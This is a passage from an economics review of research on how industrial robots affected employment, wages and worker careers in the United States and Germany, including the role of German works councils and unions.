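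The gap in the American data on robots by industry before 2004 barely affected the estimates. When Acemoglu and Restrepo filled it in a second way, they found an employment loss of 0.40 percentage points and a wage loss of 0.80 percent, close to their main estimates.

Together, these checks make it likely that robots reduced employment and wages in exposed regions before 2007. The size of the effect is much less certain because so much of the evidence comes from one industry.

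### What happened in plants that bought robots

Plants that adopt robots tend to grow. Adrianto, Ben-Ner and Urtasun (2025), in *Robots and Work*, compared American factories that adopted robots between 2010 and 2022 with non-adopters in the same industries and labor markets. Adopters increased employment by about 15 percent relative to non-adopters and posted about 150 percent more job advertisements. They also asked for more technical skills, such as design and maintenance, from people who work with robots.

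The adopters' growth is consistent with the regional job losses because plants without robots lost employment, which Adrianto and colleagues attribute to competition from the adopters. Suppose that adopters employ a fifth of an industry's workers and grow by 15 percent, which adds 3 percent to the industry's employment. If the other plants shrink by just 4 percent, the industry loses jobs overall. The 15 percent gap also overstates the adopters' growth, since part of it comes from the decline of the plants they are compared with.

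Plants also choose when to buy robots, and a plant that expects more orders has reason both to buy robots and to hire workers. Labor costs influence the choice too. In *Minimum Wages and Rise of the Robots*, Brynjolfsson, Li and colleagues (2026) linked records of robot imports to Census Bureau data on individual plants from 1992 to 2021. They compared similar firms on either side of state borders and found that a 10 percent rise in the minimum wage increased robot adoption by about 8 percent. Because they studied why plants adopt robots, their results do not show what happened to employment afterward. The results do show that adopters and non-adopters can differ in ways that directly affect employment, so simple comparisons between them are unreliable.

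### What happened to individual workers

The American studies count jobs in regions and plants, but they seldom follow the people who held them. The census and survey data behind the regional estimates cover different people each time. If a commuting zone loses 100 welding jobs, the data can't show whether employers dismissed 100 welders or did not replace 100 who retired. They therefore can't show whether the loss fell on existing workers or on new workers who would have taken those jobs.

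The fall in wages is ambiguous for the same reason. Employers may have held down the pay of existing staff or offered less to new ones. Dismissed workers may also have found jobs that paid less. Adjusting for age and education doesn't distinguish between these possibilities.

Researchers also cannot tell from these data how many workers kept their employer but changed tasks, for example from welding to maintaining the welding robots. A plant's total employment can stay the same whether it retrains its welders or dismisses them and hires technicians. To distinguish these cases, researchers would need each worker's employer and occupation over many years, and the date the plant installed its robots. State unemployment insurance records link American workers to their employers, but most do not include occupation. The import records used by Brynjolfsson and colleagues help with the date, though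 they may miss plants that bought foreign robots through an American supplier. German social security records include occupation, so researchers there have followed individual workers for decades.

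## What did robots do to German employment and wages?

Dauth and colleagues used German social security records to estimate how robots affected employment and wages between 1994 and 2014. Each additional industrial robot in a district was associated with about 1.7 fewer manufacturing jobs and 2.0 more jobs in other sectors, relative to less exposed districts. The net gain of 0.3 jobs is too small to distinguish from zero. Average wages hardly changed, falling slightly in manufacturing and rising slightly in other sectors. Because the estimates for each sector are imprecise, the evidence that robots did not greatly reduce total employment is stronger than the evidence that new service jobs exactly replaced the lost factory jobs.

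### Which sectors lost and gained jobs

The records cover nearly all employees except civil servants, and leave out the self-employed. Dauth and colleagues counted the jobs in each of 402 districts on June 30 in 1994 and 2014, counting each part-time job as half. Over those twenty years, manufacturing employment fell by 9.7 percent in the average district, while employment in other sectors, mostly services, rose by 4.7 percent. The table shows how much these changes differed between districts for each additional predicted robot per 1,000 workers. The parentheses give the ordinary standard error, followed by the shift-share standard error.

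| Effect of one more robot per 1,000 workers | All sectors | Manufacturing | Other sectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employment, percent | 0.069 (0.137; 0.177) | −0.466 (0.160; 0.293) | 0.724 (0.327; 0.458) |
| Average wage, percent | −0.040 (0.045; 0.031) | −0.112 (0.066; 0.079) | 0.093 (0.042; 0.064) |
| Total wages paid, percent | 0.057 (0.153; 0.207) | −0.525 (0.201; 0.356) | 0.574 (0.254; 0.384) |
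| Jobs per robot | 0.3 | −1.7 | 2.0 |

The last row comes from a separate regression on the number of jobs relative to population. One more robot per 1,000 workers lowered manufacturing jobs by 0.048 percent of the population. The average district had 28 jobs in the records for every 100 residents, so 1,000 workers correspond to about 3,570 residents, and each additional robot lowered manufacturing jobs by 0.048 percent of 3,570, or 1.7. This conversion assumes that robots did not change the population. *Adjusting to Robots* (Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues, 2018), an earlier version of the study, supports this assumption. It found no effect on population growth between 2004 and 2014.

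Business services accounted for almost nine-tenths of the gain outside manufacturing (0.638 of the 0.724 percent). These firms work for other firms under contract, for example in information technology, cleaning or security. Consumer services, such as restaurants and hairdressers, contributed only 0.051 percent, and the effects on construction and the public sector were close to zero. Dauth and colleagues conclude that the new jobs came from spending by local firms rather than households. A plant that expands with the help of robots needs more of the services that robots can't provide.

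Outsourcing could produce the same pattern. If a car plant replaces its own cleaners with a contractor's, the records show fewer manufacturing jobs and more business service jobs, although people are doing the same work in the same building. Dauth and colleagues say automation could conceivably have sped up outsourcing, but they do not estimate how much of the gain in service jobs outsourcing explains. To the extent that it does, robots destroyed and created fewer jobs than the sector figures suggest, though the net effect would be the same.

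Jobs building robots do not seem to explain the gain. In the 2017 version of their study, Dauth and colleagues identified nine districts with a large robot maker, and total employment there did not grow faster than elsewhere. The test was rough because they knew where the firms were but not how many people each one employed.

### What the estimates mean for a typical district

Over the two decades, a district at the 25th percentile of exposure could expect to gain 1.4 robots per 1,000 workers and one at the 75th percentile 4.5, a difference of 3.1. To illustrate the effect on total employment, Dauth and colleagues multiply this difference by 0.05, the coefficient from their simplest regression. Employment in the more exposed district would grow by 0.155 percentage points more, or roughly 100 full-time jobs in a district of average size.

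The same calculation with the estimates in the table gives the change in each sector:

- manufacturing employment: 3.1 × (−0.466) = −1.4 percent
- employment in other sectors: 3.1 × 0.724 = +2.2 percent
- total employment: 3.1 × 0.069 = +0.2 percent.

Manufacturing provided about 30 percent of jobs in the average district, so a 1.4 percent fall in manufacturing jobs and a 2.2 percent rise in other jobs should have raised total employment by about 1.1 percent, rather than 0.2 percent. The figures probably differ because the most exposed districts started with relatively few jobs outside manufacturing. In a car town with a small service sector, a few hundred new service jobs are a large percentage increase.

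The figures per robot avoid this problem because they have a common base. An average district had about 59,000 full-time jobs, so 3.1 more robots per 1,000 workers means about 184 more robots. Those robots would have removed about 310 manufacturing jobs and added about 370 other jobs, a net gain of 60 over twenty years. Robots therefore had little effect on employment in most districts. Even the manufacturing loss is small compared with the sector's average decline of 9.7 percent.

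### How certain is the offset?

Dauth and colleagues write in their abstract that new service jobs "fully offset" the displacement in manufacturing. This matches their point estimates, but the estimates are imprecise. With shift-share standard errors, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from a loss of 1.04 percent to a gain of 0.11 percent for manufacturing, and from a loss of 0.17 percent to a gain of 1.62 percent for other sectors. Neither effect is statistically significant at the 5 percent level, though both would be with ordinary standard errors. The true gain in other sectors could be half the loss in manufacturing, or several times as large.

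Dauth and colleagues estimated the effect on total employment directly, rather than by adding two uncertain estimates. With shift-share standard errors, the 95 percent interval runs from a loss of 1.9 jobs per robot to a gain of 2.5. With ordinary standard errors, which are larger here, it runs from a loss of 4.0 to a gain of 4.6. Robots could therefore have reduced total employment in German districts, but probably not by six jobs per robot.

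Without the control for investment in computers and communications equipment, the net effect changes from a small gain to a small loss, with each robot removing 2.0 manufacturing jobs and adding 1.6 elsewhere. Dauth and colleagues report in their online appendix that regressions without the instrument give a loss of 1.4 manufacturing jobs and a gain of 1.8 jobs elsewhere.

The pattern is similar in larger regions, but the gain outside manufacturing is smaller. Many Germans commute across district borders, so some of a plant's effects may appear in neighboring districts. When Dauth and colleagues combined the districts into 141 commuting zones, which are closer to the American units, the loss in manufacturing was 0.41 percent and the gain outside it was 0.43 percent, compared with a gain of 0.72 percent in the main analysis. The estimates are even less precise with so few regions.

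The twenty-year average may also hide a change for the worse. If the analysis stops in 2007, before the financial crisis, the manufacturing loss is only 0.13 percent and the gain in other sectors is 0.40 percent. In the 2017 version, Dauth and colleagues split the period in half and found no notable harm to employment from 1994 to 2004, but a significant loss of total employment from 2004 to 2014, with low- and medium-skilled workers affected most. A faster increase in robots cannot explain the difference, because exposure rose at least as much in the first decade. The second decade includes a deep manufacturing recession, and the significance of the result rests on ordinary standard errors, so it is weak evidence that robots had become more harmful. Still, it is a reason not to assume that the effect in Germany is always zero.

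### Wages

Dauth and colleagues compared the average daily wages of full-time workers in 18 groups defined by sex, age and education. In the district at the 75th percentile of exposure, manufacturing wages grew about 0.35 percent less over the twenty years than in the district at the 25th percentile, and wages in other sectors grew about 0.3 percent more. Neither difference is statistically significant with shift-share standard errors. Wages and employment moved in the same direction in each sector, as one would expect if robots reduced the demand for labor in factories and raised it in services.

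Even within these groups, average pay can rise because low-paid workers lose their jobs, so the true effect on manufacturing pay could be worse than the estimate. Dauth and colleagues advise caution about the estimate and consider records of individual workers' earnings more reliable. Those records show gains for some workers and losses for others.

Robots might also lower pay by weakening workers' bargaining position. Byambasuren (2025) estimates that workers at an average German manufacturer receive 79 cents of each additional euro they produce. Exposure to robots increased employers' power over the pay of routine workers, but only in parts of eastern Germany where unions were weak and workers struggled to find jobs elsewhere. Such a local effect would barely change a national average.

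Some evidence suggests that owners gained more than employees. In the 2018 version of their study, Dauth and colleagues compared a district at the 75th percentile of exposure to robots with one at the 25th. Between 2004 and 2014, output per worker grew 1.75 percent more in the more exposed district, and labor's share of income fell 1.3 percentage points more. Both results were statistically significant with ordinary standard errors, but the 2021 article does not repeat the result for labor's share.

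### Comparison with the United States

The German and American estimates are easiest to compare as jobs per robot. The table's American figures are derived from Acemoglu and Restrepo's estimates. They find a local employment loss of 0.39 percentage points, which equals 6.5 jobs per robot. They also find a manufacturing loss of 0.16 points, using exposure measured with European robots. That loss is 0.14 points, or 2.3 jobs per robot, when converted to American robots.

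| Local jobs per additional robot | United States, 1990–2007 | Germany, 1994–2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing | −2.3 | −1.7 |
| Other sectors | −4.2 | +2.0 |
| Total | −6.5 | +0.3 |

The total effects on employment in the two countries differ by 6.8 jobs per robot, and sectors outside manufacturing account for 6.2 of those jobs. American and German factories lost similar numbers of jobs per robot, but employment in the rest of the local economy fell in the United States and grew in Germany. An explanation based on how German factories treated their own workers is therefore incomplete unless it also explains why local services in Germany did not suffer.

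Part of the answer may be that German workers kept their incomes. The American sectors that depend on local spending lost many jobs, while the same sectors in Germany neither grew nor shrank much. Dauth and colleagues note that robots did not cause mass layoffs in Germany, which limited the harm to other local businesses. German factories shrank mostly by hiring fewer young people. But steady household spending cannot explain the growth of business services, and nearly all of that growth is associated with robots in the car industry.

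Dauth and colleagues put the German displacement effect at around half the American one, but other comparisons give different ratios. One more robot per 1,000 workers reduced manufacturing employment as a share of population by about a third as much in Germany as in the United States (0.048 percentage points compared with 0.14). The number of manufacturing jobs lost per robot was about three-quarters as large in Germany. The last two ratios differ because the German records contain fewer jobs per resident than the American data. In 2017, Dauth and colleagues had believed the gap was much wider, with American factories losing well over six jobs per robot, but in the final American results, most of the loss was outside factories.

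Chance is unlikely to explain the difference in total employment. The standard error is about 1.5 jobs per robot for the American estimate and about 2.2 for the German one, using the larger of its two versions. If the estimates are independent, the gap of 6.8 jobs has a standard error of about 2.7, so it is about 2.5 times its standard error. The difference in manufacturing alone, 0.6 jobs, is well within the margin of error. A single industry provides much of the evidence in both countries, which weakens these calculations as well as the studies behind them.

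One more robot per 1,000 workers lowered hourly wages by 0.77 percent in American commuting zones, but lowered daily wages by only 0.04 percent in German districts. Even the largest fall within the German confidence interval, about 0.13 percent, is only a sixth of the American estimate.

The German and American estimates cover different periods, but matching the periods more closely would widen the gap between them. Up to 2007, the German estimate is a 0.2 percent gain in total employment per additional robot per 1,000 workers, though it is not statistically significant.

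### Earlier versions and later studies

The 2017 and 2018 versions of the German study both reported a loss of 2.1 manufacturing jobs per robot. Dauth and colleagues multiplied this by the 130,000 robots that German firms added and calculated that robots had eliminated about 275,000 manufacturing jobs, or 23 percent of the sector's decline since 1994. With the final estimate of 1.7, the same calculation gives about 220,000 jobs, or 18 percent. Both totals assume that the difference between regions equals the national effect. Dauth and colleagues wrote in 2018 that accounting for how regions affect each other would reduce the total by 10 to 15 percent.

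In the earlier versions, job gains outside manufacturing offset less of the loss within it. The 2018 paper describes these gains as almost two jobs per robot, but its coefficient implies about 1.5, which leaves a net loss of 0.6 jobs per robot. The 2021 article reports a net gain of 0.3. The total effect is not distinguishable from zero in any version.

The early results also looked more certain. In the 2018 version, the loss of manufacturing jobs and the gain in jobs elsewhere were both significant at the 5 percent level because Dauth and colleagues used only ordinary standard errors. The earlier versions divided the robot data among 72 industries, although the International Federation of Robotics reports only 25. The 2021 article uses the original 25 and adds the shift-share standard errors.

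Later research on German regions is divided. Neumann (2025) found that rising productivity went together with regional job growth over the past decade. This is consistent with a strong productivity effect, but the study covers digital technology in general, so it can't isolate the effect of robots.

The main contrary evidence comes from Gathmann and Grimm (2023), in *Advances in Digital Technologies in Europe and their Local Labor Market Effects*. They found that advances in robotics reduced total local employment in Germany, especially in manufacturing. They also found that low-skilled workers lost jobs inside and outside factories. Like Dauth and colleagues, they found no effect on average local wages.

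Gathmann and Grimm measured exposure to robots using patents rather than robot counts. They searched the titles and abstracts of European patents for robotics terms, identified the industries likely to use each invention, and calculated each region's exposure from its mix of industries. Their data on German employers run from 1990 to 2018. They also controlled for trade, computer investment and the local industry mix, so different controls are unlikely to be the main reason their result differs.

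The measure of technology is a more likely reason. Patents cover inventions that German factories may not have installed, and they include service robots as well as industrial ones. A region could therefore be highly exposed to new robotics patents without having many welding robots. The additional years could also matter, especially if robots became more harmful to employment after 2004. Until someone applies both measures to the same regions and years, the finding that Germany lost no jobs overall applies to industrial robots up to 2014, but not necessarily to robotics in general.

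## What happened to German workers in the industries that automated?

Robots made German factory workers more likely to stay at their plant, often in a different occupation. Dauth and colleagues found that manufacturing employment still fell in districts exposed to robots, because factories took on fewer young people and fewer workers from other factories. Average earnings hardly changed for people who were already in manufacturing in 1994, but machine operators' earnings fell noticeably. Many of the young people who would otherwise have started in a factory seem to have started in services, and nobody has yet measured whether they earned less as a result.

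### Who held the remaining jobs

Dauth and colleagues sorted the people working in each district in 2014 by where they had been in 1994. Someone with a factory job in 2014 might have been at the same plant in 1994, at another plant, in another sector, in another region, out of work, or not yet in the labor market. Each person belongs to exactly one group, so the effects on the groups add up to the total effect. The table gives the effect of one more predicted robot per 1,000 workers as a percentage of the sector's employment in 1994, with shift-share standard errors in parentheses.

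| Where the workers of 2014 were in 1994 | Manufacturing | Other sectors |
|---|---|---|
| Same plant | +0.172 (0.080) | −0.050 (0.030) |
| Another plant in the same sector | −0.250 (0.123) | −0.038 (0.027) |
| Not yet in the labor market | −0.247 (0.141) | +0.568 (0.348) |
| The other sector, same district | −0.049 (0.044) | −0.015 (0.006) |
| Another region | −0.004 (0.063) | +0.210 (0.113) |
| Not employed | −0.088 (0.041) | +0.050 (0.039) |
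| Total | −0.466 (0.293) | +0.724 (0.458) |

For every 100 factory jobs lost to robots, 37 more incumbent workers stayed at their original plant but 54 fewer moved to another factory, a net loss of 17 jobs among incumbents. The other 83 were jobs that 53 entrants and 30 people from other sectors, other regions or unemployment would otherwise have taken.

Moves between factories fell as much as the number of entrants did, so incumbents who left their plant, for whatever reason, had a harder time finding another factory job. *Roboter sind bislang keine Job-Killer* (2017), a Böckler Impuls newsletter article on the first version of the study, is therefore a little too simple in attributing the lost factory jobs to lower hiring of young people rather than to layoffs.

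Growth in service jobs offset the loss of factory jobs, but the new jobs mostly did not go to displaced factory workers. If anything, slightly fewer people moved from manufacturing into other sectors in the same district. Entrants account for 78 percent of the gain in jobs outside manufacturing and people from other regions for 29 percent, while the other groups together shrank slightly.

### How jobs can become fewer and more stable

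A plant can shrink without dismissing anyone, because people retire and quit every year. Suppose a factory has 100 workers in 1994. Without robots, 40 of them are still there in 2014, and the factory has hired 60 others. With robots, it needs only 90 workers in 2014. If 45 of the original workers stay, it has room for 45 newcomers instead of 60. The factory then has ten fewer jobs, but its original workers are more likely to still work there.

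Dauth and colleagues suggest two reasons why plants kept more of their workers. Dismissals are expensive in Germany, and plants that install robots often expand and need people for the remaining tasks. Both explanations rest on the assumption that staying was good for the worker, but workers who would have left for better jobs also stay when neighboring factories stop hiring. The decomposition doesn't measure whether people wanted to be where they ended up, so some of the extra stability may reflect a lack of alternatives.

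The figures also provide little information about older workers, because most people who were over 45 in 1994 had retired by 2014 and would be missing from the count regardless of how robots had affected them.

### New occupations in the same plant

About three-quarters of the retention effect (0.129 of the 0.172 percent) comes from people who were at the same plant in 2014 but in a different occupation. Dauth and colleagues used only 54 broad occupational groups, so a change of duties within a group does not count as a change of occupation.

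Suppose, as an example of such a move, that a machine operator in 1994 puts sheets of metal into a press, starts it and takes out the finished parts. The plant then buys a robot to load and unload the press, and teaches the operator to program the robot and deal with faults. By 2014, social security records list the operator as a technician at the same plant. Dauth and colleagues do not report which moves were most common, but they found that incumbents rarely, if ever, went to university to make them.

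Dauth and colleagues found that between 1994 and 2014, workers who stayed at their plant in exposed districts moved toward occupations with higher typical pay, more graduates, more abstract tasks (such as planning and analysis) and fewer routine ones. The improvement in typical pay was about two and a half times as large for them as for people who moved to another factory. The study rated each occupation by its median pay and share of graduates in 1994, and by the tasks that about 20,000 workers described in a 1991 survey.

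The average changes are small. Among workers who stayed at their plant, the share of routine tasks fell by about 0.4 percentage points more in a district at the 75th percentile of robot exposure than in one at the 25th, and the share of abstract tasks rose by about 0.2 points more. Most of these workers would have kept the same occupation with or without robots, so the change could still have been large for a few. However, none of these improvements is statistically significant at the 5 percent level with shift-share standard errors. They also reflect an occupation's typical pay, which may differ from what a newcomer earned.

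The mix of factory jobs also shifted away from routine work. Each additional robot removed about 2.3 manufacturing jobs in the most routine occupations and added about 0.6 in the others, for the net loss of 1.7 jobs per robot. The estimated gain of 0.6 is too imprecise to show that factories created non-routine jobs, and in percentage terms the estimate for those jobs is negative.

### What happened to individual earnings

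Average wages can change just because different people have jobs, so Dauth and colleagues also followed 720,562 people who worked in manufacturing in 1994, were aged 22 to 44 and had been in their job for at least two years. They added up each person's days of work and earnings from 1995 to 2014, including any from later jobs outside manufacturing.

In this analysis, exposure is the number of robots that the worker's original industry added per 1,000 workers. It is much higher than exposure for districts, because districts also include people who work outside factories. Exposure was 5.5 for a worker at the 25th percentile and 26.1 for one at the 75th. The table compares these two workers by multiplying Dauth and colleagues' estimates by the gap of 20.5 robots. Earnings are given as a percentage of one year's pay at the 1994 level, so −20 would mean a loss of 1 percent a year for twenty years.

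| Difference over twenty years | Days of work | Earnings, percent of one year's pay |
|---|---|---|
| Original plant, same occupation | +71 | +12.6 |
| Original plant, different occupation | +101 | +30.7 |
| Other employers, same occupation | −124 | −45.0 |
| Other employers, different occupation | −18 | −7.0 |
| All jobs | +30 | −8.7 |

The more exposed worker spent 171 more days at the original plant. A worker at the 90th percentile of exposure spent 894 more days (almost two and a half years) there than a worker at the 10th. More than half of the additional time was in a different occupation, which agrees with the results for districts.

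Over the twenty years, the average worker's total earnings were lower by 8.7 percent of one year's pay, or about €3,400. That is less than €200 a year and is not statistically significant. But the 95 percent confidence interval runs from a loss of 53 percent of a year's pay to a gain of 36 percent, so robots could still have cost the average exposed worker half a year's pay over the period.

Dauth and colleagues conclude that workers who stayed at their plant gained and those who had to leave lost. The table supports this less directly than it may seem, because it divides workers' earnings by where they earned them instead of comparing workers who stayed with workers who left. Someone who stays at a plant half a year longer earns an extra half a year's pay there and has half a year less to earn money elsewhere, even if pay rates stay the same.

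The 171 additional days at the original plant are 47 percent of a year, and the additional earnings there are 43 percent of a year's pay. By this rough calculation, the longer stay explains the whole gain, and there is no sign of higher pay per day. Workers spent 142 fewer days at other employers, or 39 percent of a year, but lost 52 percent of a year's pay there. This could mean that people who had to leave found worse jobs, as Dauth and colleagues believe, or that people who stayed missed the raises that often come with a voluntary change of employer. Either way, the benefit to those who stayed was mainly a more secure job.

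The retention effect looks solid. Dauth and colleagues repeated the analysis for people who worked in manufacturing in 1978 and followed them until 1994. Workers in the industries that would later buy many robots did not stay longer at their plants in that period, so the effect does not simply reflect a habit of long service in car making. But workers in those industries already worked somewhat more days in total before 1994, which suggests that robots did not cause the 30-day gain in the table.

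### Which occupations lost

The average effect on earnings was small, but it differed greatly between occupations. Over twenty years, machine operators at the 75th percentile of exposure earned less than those at the 25th by about 41 percent of one year's pay, or roughly 2 percent of pay each year. Workers in processing and maintenance lost about half as much. Clerical and sales staff, security guards and transport workers had small losses. The estimates are positive for managers and for engineers and scientists, but too small to be statistically significant.

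Machine operators in the car industry, which added over 100 robots per 1,000 workers, could have lost much more. If losses rise in proportion to robots, an operator there lost about two years' pay over the two decades compared with an operator in an industry that added none. This extrapolation depends on one industry, where pay could have changed for many other reasons.

Differences by education are less clear. Workers with an apprenticeship and workers with no qualification had similar losses, and graduates had gains, but the confidence intervals are wide. Occupation predicted the effect of robots much better than education did. Two workers with the same apprenticeship could fare differently if one operated a machine and the other worked in the plant's technical office.

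According to Böckler Impuls, an earlier version of the paper, from 2017, found that automation reduced the earnings of a large share of employees, especially skilled workers with mid-level qualifications, while graduates gained and company profits rose. The final version ranks winners and losers the same way but finds an average effect close to zero.

### Employment in plants that adopted robots

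Dauth and colleagues could not observe which plants had robots. In 2019, a large annual survey of German employers asked about robots for the first time. In *Robots, Occupations, and Worker Age* (2023), Deng, Müller and colleagues used the answers to identify 116 manufacturing plants that installed their first robot between 2015 and 2018. They linked these plants to social security records and compared them, from three years before the first robot to one year after, with plants that never had robots.

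Employment at the adopting plants rose by about 5 percent relative to other plants, and hiring rose by 24 percent in the year the robot arrived. The table shows the final estimates for each group in the year after adoption, from *Wie Roboter die betriebliche Beschäftigungsstruktur verändern* (Müller and Plümpe 2025).

| Group | Change in employment | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Simple manual workers | +2% | 6 |
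| Skilled manual workers | +6% | 6 |
| Technicians and engineers | +8% | 4 |
| Managers | +10% | 5 |
| All workers aged 20 to 34 | +14% | 4 |

No group of workers shrank. Simple manual workers, whose jobs contain the most routine tasks, became a smaller share of the workforce, but their number stayed about the same. More of them left, and the plants hired others in their place. More older workers left too. In *Organized Labor Versus Robots?*, Findeisen, Dauth and Schlenker (2025) followed incumbent production workers through the same kind of event and found that retention rose only in plants with a works council.

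As with the American plants, a rise in orders could explain both the robots and the hiring, so Deng and colleagues accept that their estimate for total employment may be too high. They are more confident in the changes in the mix of workers, since a general rise in orders should not favor engineers over machine operators. The result for young workers calls for some caution, because the number of young workers at these plants was already rising relative to the other plants before the robots arrived.

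### Why adopting plants hired young people while their industries did not

Industries with many robots hired fewer young people, even though individual plants hired more when they got robots. Deng and colleagues think the decline took place at competitors without robots, and they found that the number of young workers fell at the plants in their comparison group. Such competitors are common, since only about 8 percent of manufacturing plants used robots in 2018, according to *Robot Adoption at German Plants*.

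*Robots and Firm Investment* (Benmelech and Zator, 2023), which uses the same employer survey, fits this explanation. It found that German firms with robots increased employment, while employment in the industries and regions with the most robots grew about 0.03 percent a year more slowly than elsewhere. It also found that firms tend to invest in robots when they struggle to find suitable workers, so a lack of young applicants may be a cause of automation as well as a result. Dauth and colleagues' instrument would not remove this problem if the same industries were short of young recruits all over Europe.

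The two sets of results also describe different events. Deng and colleagues studied plants that installed their first robot and followed them for only a year afterward. The big car plants, which provide much of the evidence in the regional study, had robots long before 2015 and kept adding more. A plant that hires technicians to set up its first robot might still replace fewer of its retiring workers over the next twenty years. No German study has yet followed plants long enough to find out.

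Robots probably did not take over young people's tasks in particular. Using a survey of German workers, Deng and colleagues found that young and old workers in the same occupation did about the same share of routine work. If young people entering the workforce still bore more of the loss of factory jobs, the more likely reason is that employers find it easier not to hire someone than to dismiss someone.

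### Did entrants lose?

Dauth and colleagues point out that the shift of young people into services is relative to what they would otherwise have done. A school leaver who would have joined the car plant if it had been hiring started at, say, an IT contractor instead; nobody moved from a factory to an office. The evidence is that fewer entrants went into factories and more went into other sectors, but those need not be the same kind of people. A new office job in Ingolstadt might go to a graduate, while the young man who would have become a welder takes a job as a security guard.

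Entrants seem to have gained more jobs than they lost. If the jobs lost and gained per robot divide in the same proportions as the percentages in the first table, entrants lost about 0.9 factory jobs per robot and gained about 1.6 jobs elsewhere. The estimated gain is very uncertain. Its confidence interval includes zero, so the data are also compatible with a net loss.

It is harder to say whether the new jobs were as good. In exposed districts, the jobs held by people under 30 shifted from routine tasks toward abstract ones, and more young people went to university instead of completing an apprenticeship. This suggests that some found better work. But most of the new jobs were in business services, which employ cleaners and guards as well as programmers, and average wages grew faster in manufacturing than in other sectors over these two decades. New workers without a degree who didn't get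 a job at a large car plant may have missed out on the best-paid work available to them.

The earnings study cannot show whether young people entering the workforce lost or gained, because everyone in it already had a factory job in 1994. To find that out, researchers would have to compare the careers of young people who left school in districts more and less exposed to robots, including those who moved away.

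## Did works councils and unions protect workers when robots arrived?

Works councils probably helped German production workers keep their jobs when their plants installed robots, at least where employers could easily have replaced them. Findeisen and colleagues found that a plant's first robot made its production workers about 4 percentage points more likely to stay there if the plant had a council, and no more likely if it did not. The evidence on unions is weaker. Robots removed fewer factory jobs in regions where more people belonged to a union, but the difference could be due to chance. Plants with councils kept more of their existing workers but hired fewer new ones, and there is no sign that councils raised total employment.

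### What a works council can do about robots

A works council can't stop an employer from buying a robot, but it has more influence over what happens to the workers afterward. The table shows its main rights, some of which apply only in companies with more than 20 employees.

| Decision | The council's right | If the two sides disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Buying robots and redesigning jobs | Early information and consultation | Management decides |
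| Equipment that monitors workers | Joint decision | A conciliation committee decides |
| Retraining when new equipment makes skills outdated | Joint decision | A conciliation committee decides |
| Compensation for workers whom a major change harms | Negotiation of a "social plan" | A conciliation committee decides |
| Hiring, transfers and pay groups | Consent, which the council may refuse on certain grounds | A labor court decides |
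| Dismissal | A hearing beforehand, and objection on certain grounds | Management may still dismiss, and the worker may sue |

Suppose a car supplier with 300 employees wants robots to take over the work of its 40 welders. Management must tell the works council early enough for the council to suggest changes, such as training half the welders to run the robots, but management may reject the suggestions. Management must also negotiate compensation for the welders who would lose out. If the talks fail, either side can turn to a conciliation committee made up of equal numbers from each side and a neutral chair. The committee can impose a compensation plan and settle disputes about retraining, but it can't order the supplier to keep all 40 welders.

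A German supplier must consult its works council before dismissing a welder, or the dismissal is void. The council can object that the welder could do another job in the company, if necessary after reasonable retraining. The supplier can still dismiss the welder, although Findeisen and colleagues describe the objection as a veto that only a labor court can overrule. But if the welder then sues, the supplier must usually keep employing them until the case ends, so an objection makes a dismissal slower and more expensive.

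The supplier also needs the council's consent to hire an outside technician for the robots. The council can refuse if it has good reason to expect that existing employees will lose their jobs because of the new hire, or if it had asked management to advertise vacancies internally and management did not do so for this job. These rules give the welders a better chance at the new work.

The council also has a say in which pay group the employer assigns each worker to. This matters if a robot takes over the skilled part of a job and the employer wants to move the worker to a lower group.

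Research cited in *Do German Works Councils Counter or Foster the Implementation of Digital Technologies?* (Genz, Bellmann and Matthes, 2018) found that works councils did not make full use of their rights over training.

### How many workers have a council

Hohendanner and Kohaut (2025) report in *Tarifbindung und betriebliche Interessenvertretung* that 41 percent of private-sector employees in plants with at least five staff had a works council in 2015, though only 9 percent of these plants had one. Findeisen and colleagues report that, around that time, councils covered 9 percent of employees in plants with 5 to 50 staff and 89 percent in plants with more than 500. Overall coverage has fallen slowly, from 49 percent of employees in 1996 to 37 percent in 2024.

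Employees are much more likely to have a works council in industries that use many robots. In 2024, about 70 percent of employees at makers of capital and durable goods, including carmakers, had one. The figure was 28 percent in business services, where most of the new jobs in districts exposed to robots arose. A young person who started work at a contractor instead of a car plant was therefore much less likely to have a council.

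### Did robots remove fewer jobs where unions were strong?

Dauth and colleagues divided German districts into two roughly equal groups by the share of workers in a union in 1993. The household survey that supplied the membership figures was too small for single districts, so they used averages for 96 larger regions. They then estimated the effect of robots on factory employment separately for each group. The table shows the effect of one more robot per 1,000 workers between 1994 and 2014, as a percentage of manufacturing employment in 1994, with shift-share standard errors in parentheses.

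| Where the factory workers of 2014 were in 1994 | High-union regions | Low-union regions |
|---|---|---|
| Same plant | +0.257 (0.121) | +0.128 (0.077) |
| Another factory | −0.260 (0.130) | −0.291 (0.120) |
| Not yet in the labor market | −0.132 (0.138) | −0.422 (0.262) |
| All others | −0.121 | −0.170 |
| Total | −0.256 (0.280) | −0.754 (0.543) |

The retention effect was twice as large in high-union regions as in low-union regions, and the total loss of factory jobs was only a third as large. Dauth and colleagues infer that employers kept some workers because institutions made it hard to dismiss them, and not only because their experience was valuable. Moves to other factories fell by about the same amount in both groups of regions, which fits this interpretation because institutions that protect workers at one plant do little to help them get jobs at another.

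Both differences could easily be due to chance. The gap in retention is 0.13 and the gap in the total loss is 0.50, with standard errors of about 0.14 and 0.61 if the two sets of estimates are independent. The result for each group may also depend heavily on which of the few car towns it includes.

Regions with strong unions may differ from others in many ways, such as plant size, and Dauth and colleagues warn that the comparison is not necessarily causal. The pattern remained when they accounted for differences between federal states, and it was similar in an earlier version that divided districts by their vote for the Social Democrats in the 1980s. But that vote was closely related to union membership, so the two measures probably share many problems.

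More than half of the gap in factory jobs (0.29 of 0.50) comes from entrants, and about a quarter from workers who stayed at their plant. If unions mainly protected people who already had jobs, entrants should account for less of the gap. Unions may also have pressed employers to keep recruiting young people, or factories in these regions may simply have been doing better, which would have helped existing workers and entrants alike.

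The comparison covers only part of what might explain the difference between Germany and the United States. Dismissal law is the same throughout Germany, so comparing German regions can't show its effect. Dauth and colleagues also report this split only for factory jobs, but most of the difference between the two countries lies in other sectors.

### How the plant study worked

Findeisen and colleagues examined whether works councils themselves made a difference by studying plants that installed their first robot between 2015 and 2018. They used the same employer survey as Deng and colleagues, which also records whether a plant has a council, and linked it to social security records. They followed production workers aged 25 to 60 who had been at the plant for at least two years before the robot arrived, which excluded specialists hired to set it up.

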